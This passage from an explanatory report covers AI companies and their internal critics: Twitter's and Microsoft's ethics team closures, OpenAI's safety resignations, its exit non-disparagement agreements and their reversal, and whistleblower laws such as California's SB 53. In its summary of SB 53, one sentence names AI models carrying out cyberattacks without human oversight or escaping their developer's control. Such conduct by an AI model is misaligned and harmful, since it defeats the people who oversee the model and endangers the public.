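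Advertisers' worries began before the layoffs. On the Tuesday of that week, more than 40 civil rights and civil society groups had urged Twitter's 20 largest advertisers to suspend advertising, according to Axios' *Twitter suffers "massive drop in revenue," Elon Musk says* (2022). After the layoffs, several campaign groups called for a pause because they thought the cuts endangered content moderation, the work of removing abusive or illegal posts. Musk blamed the campaigners for the lost revenue and insisted that moderation had not changed. Moderation directly concerned advertisers because their advertisements might appear beside such posts. The ethics team did related work, studying how algorithms spread posts, but it didn't moderate them.

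Twitter's executives in charge of security, privacy and compliance resigned on 10 November 2022. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, said it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern" (The Record, *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns*, 2022). Twitter was under a 20-year order on its handling of personal data and had agreed in May to pay $150 million for violating an earlier order. It had also just laid off a team that oversaw the sharing of users' data with advertisers and researchers (Fortune, 2022). EU officials warned Twitter too, mainly about its duties to deal with illegal content and disinformation under the EU's new law on online platforms.

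A week later, seven Democratic senators asked the FTC to investigate Twitter. In a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2022), they complained that Twitter had dismissed key staff and scaled back privacy reviews, and that its new paid verification badges let scammers pose as companies and celebrities. They didn't mention the ethics team, but they cited Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who had reported poor security before Musk took over. Zatko's complaint was useful to the senators because the FTC could enforce an existing order that required Twitter to maintain security and be honest with users. The order didn't cover bias in algorithms, the ethics team's main subject.

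In 2023 another group of senators wrote to Twitter about the same order after two more executives resigned, according to Senator Wyden's office (*Wyden, Colleagues Seek Answers from Twitter on FTC Compliance*). In a March 2023 letter published by the House Judiciary Committee (2023), Republican lawmakers had already accused the FTC of investigating Twitter in response to pressure from Democrats and left-wing activists.

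Closing the ethics team probably accounted for very little of this. Musk had bought the company, halved its staff and changed its verification system within about two weeks, so nobody can isolate the effect of closing one small team. He had also taken Twitter private, so there is no share price to use in an event study.

### What a manager could have concluded

A manager comparing these closures with the Google affair could reasonably have concluded that quietly closing a team does a company less harm than firing one well-known person. Google removed two people and came under enough pressure to promise to double its ethics staff. Meta and Microsoft removed whole teams, said the work would continue elsewhere, and made no comparable promise.

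Microsoft's cuts would have been especially instructive because they came in two stages. In October 2022 the company transferred most of the team, which seems to have gone unreported until Platformer covered it five months later. By March only about seven people remained. The transfers had made a public dispute less likely, and a dispute over seven layoffs out of 10,000 would probably have done the company less harm.

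No manager has said on record that they drew this lesson, and the need to save money or release products faster would explain the closures without it. Closing a team quietly also has risks. Transferred employees can still talk to reporters, and Platformer obtained a recording of Montgomery's meeting. The company may also lose advice it later needs. In February 2023, a month before Microsoft closed the team, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, another maker of image generators, alleging that it had used over 12 million Getty pictures without permission. Microsoft's ethicists had raised a similar concern the year before, writing that few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train AI on their work.

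## OpenAI in 2024: safety resignations and the reversal on exit agreements

In November 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave together in support of their chief executive, and they got what they wanted within days. Thousands of Google employees had signed a letter protesting over Gebru, but without a similar threat.

### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On Monday morning around 500 employees, including several executives, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the 770 staff, or 97%, had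 signed by the end of that day.

The threat was credible because Altman had arranged to take most of the signers with him to Microsoft. They also had a financial interest in his return. OpenAI had been preparing a sale of employees' shares, which in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). No investor would have paid that price for a company without its staff.

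Some people may have signed because it was awkward not to. Only 23 employees had not signed by Monday night, so they were easy to identify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was among the few who never signed. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said a company lawyer later asked him what he had been doing during the board dispute and whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI.

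The employees had used their leverage against the board, whose job was to restrain management. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman as chief executive. When it failed, the safety researchers close to Sutskever were left working for Altman, who knew that almost everyone else had backed him.

### Two firings over alleged leaks

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters could not establish what either had allegedly leaked.

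Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Transformer summarises. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient" and shown it to colleagues and some of the leadership. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. Several months after that, OpenAI fired him over a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had taken out anything sensitive and that staff often shared documents this way. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public. He said the company told him that without the memo he would have received only another warning.

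OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article. The article also revealed that in early 2023 a hacker had stolen details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum. Executives told the staff but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or treat the theft as a national security matter because, as far as they knew, the hacker was a private person not working for another country. Security was therefore a real problem at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the firing.

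The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, accepts Aschenbrenner's version and notes that one could call his offence "going outside the chain of command" or call the firing punishment for whistleblowing. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule more strictly because Aschenbrenner was a critic, as Google may have done with Margaret Mitchell. Settling that would require knowing what OpenAI did about other employees who showed similar documents to outsiders. No staff petition for either man is known.

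### The resignations and the 20% pledge

Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers. As Aschenbrenner explained to Patel, this is unlikely to work once models are far more capable than people, because no rater could follow, for example, a million lines of complex code. The team was looking for a method that would still work then. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

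Fortune (2024) reported that William Saunders left OpenAI early in 2024 and Daniel Kokotajlo left in April. Kokotajlo said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. On 14 May Sutskever announced he was leaving. Leike followed immediately, then publicly questioned the company's commitment to studying long-term risks. By 23 May their team no longer existed.

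Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised computing power. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company had decided not to keep the commitment, and that it was "how a lot of people were recruited". OpenAI had described the work as a four-year effort, so it could have argued that most of the computing power was due later if it had not closed the team after ten months.

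The pledge was the kind of unenforceable promise that Karpoff and colleagues linked to larger reputational losses. OpenAI lost researchers, some to its rival Anthropic, but did not restore the 20%.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI, left in October 2024. OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, but he left on good terms and said he wanted to publish more freely. The episode resembles the closures at Meta and Microsoft, except that a senior departing employee said publicly that the company was unprepared, which OpenAI's standard exit paperwork would have made very expensive six months earlier.

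### How the exit agreements worked

Employees at OpenAI, as at many start-ups, receive much of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value. Equity "vests" on a schedule, and employees tend to assume that once it has vested it belongs to them, just like salary already paid. OpenAI's contracts allowed the company to take it back. The news site Vox obtained hundreds of pages of exit documents, and Kelsey Piper's second report for Vox (2024) describes how the company used them:

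1. The founding documents of the company that held staff equity said that anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, or their vested equity would vanish. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and choose who could take part in share sales. Altman signed these documents on 10 April 2023.
2. When someone left, OpenAI sent a letter telling them to sign the release in order to keep their equity. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days, not 60.
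3. The agreement they had to sign contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. It also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. In return they kept the equity they had already earned.
4. If they asked for more time, perhaps to find a lawyer, the company resisted. One representative wrote that not signing "could impact your equity" and that this was "true for everyone".
5. When one former employee still refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his equity. It told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares to investors.

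The threat to bar people from tender offers was almost as serious as the threat to cancel their equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so someone barred from every tender offer would own equity worth millions of dollars with no way to sell it. OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

In the earlier example, a company paid $500,000 in severance to buy a critic's silence. OpenAI paid nothing extra, because it offered departing employees vested equity they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back that equity was "egregious and unusual".

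The secrecy clause kept the arrangement going because former employees could not warn colleagues who were about to leave, and each departing employee had perhaps a week to decide alone. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the agreements silenced hundreds of former employees while many current employees had no idea. The agreements may also have helped Altman in November 2023, when former staff who might have supported the board had a strong financial reason to say nothing.

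### What Vox revealed and how OpenAI responded

Kokotajlo refused to sign, and was apparently the first to refuse. Vox published Piper's first report on Friday 17 May, three days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Piper wrote that the agreement forbade former staff from ever criticising OpenAI, and that they could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign it or broke it.

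Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said that he had not known about the provision and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

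On Wednesday 22 May Piper reported that Altman's signature was on the founding documents and Kwon's was on a letter that plainly told a departing employee to sign or lose their equity. That day Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting. OpenAI also announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On Thursday it wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

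OpenAI abandoned its five-year-old practice on exit agreements six days after the first report, whereas at Google, Gebru still did not have her job back after eleven weeks of protest.

Altman's claim not to have known is still disputed. A chief executive can sign long corporate documents without reading them, and OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the apparent contradiction. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

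The release also excluded people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return, and outsiders can't tell who these people are. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release, and asked others to do so. Former employees who stay silent may still be under contract, or may just have nothing to say.

### The Right to Warn letter

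On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the release, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, came from OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The only current employee of any company who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Seven months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter supporting its chief executive.

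The letter explains why the signers thought existing law did not protect them. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated, so a company could take them without breaking any law. Their confidentiality agreements, meanwhile, let them raise such concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

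| Request | What OpenAI has done | What other companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | Dropped the standard clause in May 2024, before the letter, but kept mutual ones | Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had stopped putting such clauses in severance agreements |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Has run an anonymous line since April 2024, also before the letter; it leads to OpenAI's own staff | Anthropic has published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules |
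| Freedom to raise concerns with the public and others, if trade secrets stay protected | Protects reports to authorities, with no general promise about the public | No known commitment |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Still forbids revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects it | No known commitment |

The letter can't have caused OpenAI's two clearest steps, which came before it. It may have had more effect on OpenAI's decision to publish a policy on raising concerns that October, though that followed other pressure too. In July, insiders had complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require them to get permission before going to regulators, which the company denied. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* connects the policy's publication to that dispute and raises the question of how much of the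 policy is public relations.

Few other companies have followed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, surveyed AI companies for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Musk's company xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, reported in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies as of January 2026.

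### A board committee and a policy on raising concerns

On 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on the risks of future models. Altman was one of its first members, so he was reviewing his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined later. In September OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without Altman, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it the power to delay the release of a model. OpenAI had announced the committee in May along with the start of training for its next major model, so it might have wanted one even if nobody had resigned.

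Staff concerns can reach the board's committee, but employees have no stated right to take them there themselves. The policy that OpenAI (2024) published in October was three pages long and mentioned AI safety only in connection with violations of laws or company rules. It referred complaints about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. The 13-page version that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January protects "any good-faith concern" that the company's AI could cause harm. The compliance team reviews these reports and may pass them to senior managers, an internal safety group or the board's committee.

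AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company. By its preliminary count, OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, though the company said it was already revising the policy when it received them. Another likely reason for the changes is a California law, in force since that month, that requires anonymous channels for such reports. AIWI also found that the policy does not show that its ban on retaliation is legally binding where no statute already applies, and that it gives employees no way to appeal an outcome.

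Such a policy would have helped only a little in the 2024 cases. It would have prohibited retaliation for Aschenbrenner's memo, provided he wrote it in good faith. But it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so OpenAI could still have fired him over the document he sent to outsiders, and the two sides would still have disputed the real reason. Leike's team would have gained even less. If employees had complained that OpenAI was withholding the 20%, the compliance team could have concluded that people with the authority to do so had made a business decision, and closed the matter.

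A journalist would not count as an outside authority under the policy either. It encourages staff to report internally and leaves them free to approach regulators, law enforcement and Congress. Only its appendix for the European Union describes when someone may go to the press, because EU law requires it. Yet OpenAI changed its exit agreements only after former employees gave Vox the documents.

### Whether pay explains the reversal

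OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week but never restored the computing power it had pledged to a single team. One explanation is that the exit terms threatened the pay of everyone at the company, while the pledge concerned only that team.

Business Insider reported that a typical OpenAI employee received a salary of $300,000 and about $500,000 a year in equity, so the exit terms applied to well over half of their income. Someone with two years' worth of vested equity stood to lose $1 million, or more than three years' salary. According to Bloomberg, non-disclosure terms were standard at technology companies, but some employees resented the link to their shares. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI. By contrast, most employees had no reason to fight for the 20% pledge, and perhaps had a reason not to, because other teams needed the same chips.

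OpenAI next also relaxed its rules on selling shares. In at least two earlier tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity, while former employees could sell only $2 million. Former employees working for competitors could not sell at all. In June 2024 the company gave everyone the same limit, let those at competitors take part, and promised not to enforce a clause that allowed it to buy back shares without the holder's consent. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), a repost of a CNBC story, says that both current and former employees had been worried about these rules.

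Current employees still had priority if staff wanted to sell more shares than investors wanted to buy. This mattered in December, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy $1.6 billion of equity from about 400 current and former employees who together could sell $2 billion. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that current employees could each sell up to $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million each, which had previously been the most they could sell.

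Staff concern about pay does not fully explain the reversal, because OpenAI could have promised to leave equity alone and kept enforcing the non-disparagement terms. Altman's first apology came close to that. He promised that vested equity was safe and offered to help former employees who contacted him about their old agreements. The company announced a general release from non-disparagement four days later, on the day Vox published the executives' signatures. By then OpenAI's leaders were accused of deceiving employees, and it would have been hard to defend contracts that stopped former staff from discussing the accusation.

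Cost is another possible explanation. OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, so it lost leverage but no money by giving up the threat. Equal limits in tender offers also cost it little, since outside investors pay for the shares. By contrast, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was worth a great deal to a company racing its competitors. The exit terms may also have been hard to enforce, because a contract normally has to give each side something it did not already have.

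The general release fits the cost explanation better, because it was a small concession and mainly benefited people who had already left. The speed of the response fits the pay explanation better. Both explanations predict that OpenAI would refuse, or let lapse, the demands that required large concessions and mattered to few employees, as it did with the 20% of compute. Distinguishing between the explanations would require a demand for a large concession that nearly all the staff supported. The letter of November 2023 comes closest, but the board gave way then, not the executives.

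## Lawmakers and regulators, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements before anyone in government took up the matter. Officials could still punish the company for having used the agreements, hold it to its new promises, or impose similar rules on other companies. How far they got depended on the means they used. A member of Congress can send a company a letter with questions, but a company that ignores it risks little more than bad publicity. A subpoena requires a company to hand over documents, and a court can enforce it. An official whose consent a company needs for a plan can give it in return for the company's agreement to conditions. A statute binds every company it covers, even one that has never mistreated a critic.

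### The complaint to the securities regulator

In mid-2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. On 1 July they wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that whistleblowers gave a copy of the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

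The SEC does not regulate the safety of AI models, so the whistleblowers relied on a rule about contracts. It forbids companies to hinder anyone who wants to report a possible securities offence to the agency. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) lists the four faults they alleged in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
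- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff gave up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

OpenAI's change of policy in May might not have protected it from a penalty. The whistleblowers noted in their letter that the SEC had penalised KBR, an engineering company, over a confidentiality form even though KBR had agreed to correct it. But a fine would probably have been small for a company of OpenAI's size. In January 2024 the bank J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the same rule. That is about 0.02% of the $86 billion at which investors valued OpenAI the following month.

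No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements had become public by December 2026. The agency investigates in private, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it, or never opened a case.

### Three letters to Sam Altman

On 22 July 2024 five senators, four Democrats and an independent, sent Altman twelve questions and asked for answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The senators wanted to know whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety and, if not, what share it was devoting. They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to drop any other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from share sales. They pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether it did so itself.

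OpenAI replied on 31 July, two weeks early. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, and would keep its promise of 20% over multiple years. Altman then described the pledge, which OpenAI had made to the Superalignment team alone, as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". This was much easier to satisfy, because OpenAI could count any work it called safety. NDTV's report gives no figure for what the company was spending.

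Grassley (2024) wrote the next day to request, by 15 August, the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and the number of times since then that employees had asked the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The last figure would have shown whether the consent clause affected anyone. Grassley's staff had already spoken to OpenAI twice in July and asked for records, but OpenAI had not provided them, according to a Washington Post story in the Portland Press Herald. A company spokesperson responded that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and that its policy protected reports to any government agency.

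On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent OpenAI further questions about its reply to the five senators. Kwon had mentioned OpenAI's anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff concerns. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. They asked whether the employee handbook, which now promised no retaliation, would override an employment agreement that contradicted it. They also asked about Altman's own investments, reportedly worth at least $2.8 billion, some of them in start-ups that did business with OpenAI. They requested answers by 22 August. It is unclear what OpenAI replied.

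The Integrity Line figures would have been better evidence of how OpenAI treated internal critics than any policy document. But Warren and Trahan could not force the company to produce them, because congressional subpoenas normally come from a committee or its chair. Grassley had signed as the senior minority member of the Senate Budget Committee, not its chair. None of the three letters is known to have led to a subpoena, a hearing or a penalty.

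The letters may still have had some effect. OpenAI told the senators that it had updated its documents in July and sent staff another notice about the changes. The SEC complaint, the press coverage of it or the first letter could have prompted these steps. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' chilling effect. He wanted to know what OpenAI would do to become a company that welcomed oversight.

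A 2026 dispute over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models shows the difference between a letter and a subpoena. Casar (2026), a House Democrat, called OpenAI's written answers "insufficient" but could only write again, whereas the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed a joint letter with a subpoena. Companies can resist subpoenas too, but an attorney general can put the matter before a judge. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, by California's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

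### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage than the senators because OpenAI needed their approval to restructure. A nonprofit had always controlled the company, and in 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control. Both officials supervise nonprofits. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round.

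On 23 April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, published a letter urging the two officials to stop OpenAI's restructuring. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) names Daniel Kokotajlo and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired four years earlier, among the signers. The signers wanted the officials to demand more information from OpenAI and keep the nonprofit in charge, and argued that the restructuring would also take away the officials' own power to protect the public. A year earlier, the exit agreements would have made it risky for most former employees to sign.

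OpenAI responded that the restructuring would strengthen the nonprofit and that some of "these former employees" now worked at its rival Anthropic. The organisers said none of the nine did.

In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a press release by the Delaware Department of Justice, attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But that same month OpenAI (2025) told California that many legal arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

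In October both officials agreed not to object to the revised plan, under which the nonprofit would control a new for-profit company. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October contains these conditions on safety, and Delaware obtained similar ones:

- On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
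- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions.
- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and at least one more director must do the same within a year.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

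Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone, so the conditions are far stronger than Kwon's assurances to the senators. But the conditions mostly preserved powers that the committee had held since September 2024, while making those powers harder for the company to take away. The nonprofit's control also lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up.

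The agreement's conditions strengthen the people who might listen to an internal critic, but they don't protect an employee who complains to the committee. The agreement doesn't mention severance terms or retaliation.

Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports unanswered questions about what would keep the nonprofit independent when its stake in the company was worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the organisers of the April letter, calls the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission but much better than the original proposal. The organisers' follow-up (Not For Private Gain, 2026) cites Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. Kolter did not say when, so both delays could have come before the agreement. By September 2026, OpenAI had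 not named the second nonprofit-only director, with about a month left to do so, and the organisers found no evidence that the committee had its own staff.

The former employees deserve little of the credit for the attorneys general getting involved. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter, because of news that OpenAI planned to convert. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also lobbied against the plan, and Elon Musk was suing over it. OpenAI changed course less than two weeks after the letter, but it had been in talks with the two offices for months. The former employees probably helped most by explaining what the nonprofit's control had meant inside the company, which the other groups knew less about.

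### What California's SB 53 protects

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblower chapter, which the California Legislature added to the state's labour code, works alongside an older law that protects employees who report lawbreaking in any industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the two fit together:

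| | Reporting a catastrophic risk | Reporting a breach of the law, including SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
| What they need reasonable cause to believe | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk | The developer has broken a law |
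| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another such employee who can investigate | A government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or an employee who can investigate |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. The institute points out that the law, read literally,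 would not protect someone who warned of 49 deaths.

It is also unclear who counts as responsible for safety incidents. The definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. The law excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press, as the people who gave Vox OpenAI's exit documents did.

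An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000. A fine of that size would make no difference to the company in the earlier example, for which removing a critic was worth $4 million. The lawsuit is the more serious threat because, once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the firing, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

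That rule could settle disputes like the one over Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI fired him partly for a memo on security. The company denied any connection. For the memo to qualify for protection, Aschenbrenner would have needed to hold a safety role as the law defines it and to show reasonable cause to believe that weak security created a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have had to convince a court that it would have fired him for sharing a document with outsiders even without the memo. Timnit Gebru's paper on bias and energy use would clearly not have qualified.

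SB 53 also makes some broken promises reportable. Developers may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and the largest must follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company could be breaking the law if it made a pledge like OpenAI's 20% commitment without intending to keep it. If it made the pledge in good faith and later dropped it, it probably would not be breaking the law unless the pledge was part of its framework.

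The largest developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, send the whistleblower monthly updates, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that developers need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

San Francisco Public Press's *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that even under SB 53, companies could have legally punished many of the best-known AI insiders, because the law did not cover their jobs or because they had spotted a problem before it did any harm. That seems right for people like Gebru but is less clear for OpenAI's safety researchers, whose main concern was future catastrophe.

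### The federal bill and protection elsewhere

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest proposal so far.

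In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That version also covers contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. No vote on the protections had been reported by early December 2026.

Some general whistleblower laws go further than SB 53. New York's covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who reports a danger of significant harm to even one person. Illinois widened its law in 2025 to cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive protects some disclosures to the press. It also protects family members, which could matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. An OpenAI researcher in California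 has none of these protections, because SB 53 and the older state law apply to employment contracts under California law.

### How much the exits contributed to these laws

The argument that the exits led to SB 53 starts with the bill's early drafts. The 27 February version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the same two parts. Legislators later added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Protecting staff was therefore one of the bill's original purposes, and the February version came nine months after OpenAI's exit agreements became public.

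The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 said the law ignored dangers that were not yet illegal, and called for anonymous ways to report them. For some staff, SB 53 protects reports of such dangers and provides an anonymous way to make them. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* mentions earlier calls by AI researchers for whistleblower protection.

But SB 53 had other origins. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had earlier written SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that also protected whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, then set up an expert group on frontier models. In a press release, Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, which it said would put them on an equal footing. The expert group probably explains the publishing and reporting duties better than the whistleblower chapter,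 which was in the bill before the group reported. That chapter could have come from SB 1047, from the staff departures, or from lawmakers copying states like New York.

SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from reporting to the authorities, the practice the whistleblowers complained about to the SEC. It does not ban the practices that caused the scandal at OpenAI, which were asking departing employees never to criticise the company in public and threatening their equity if they refused.

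OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing for national rules instead, while Anthropic supported it. Amendments then weakened it. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's other rules from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

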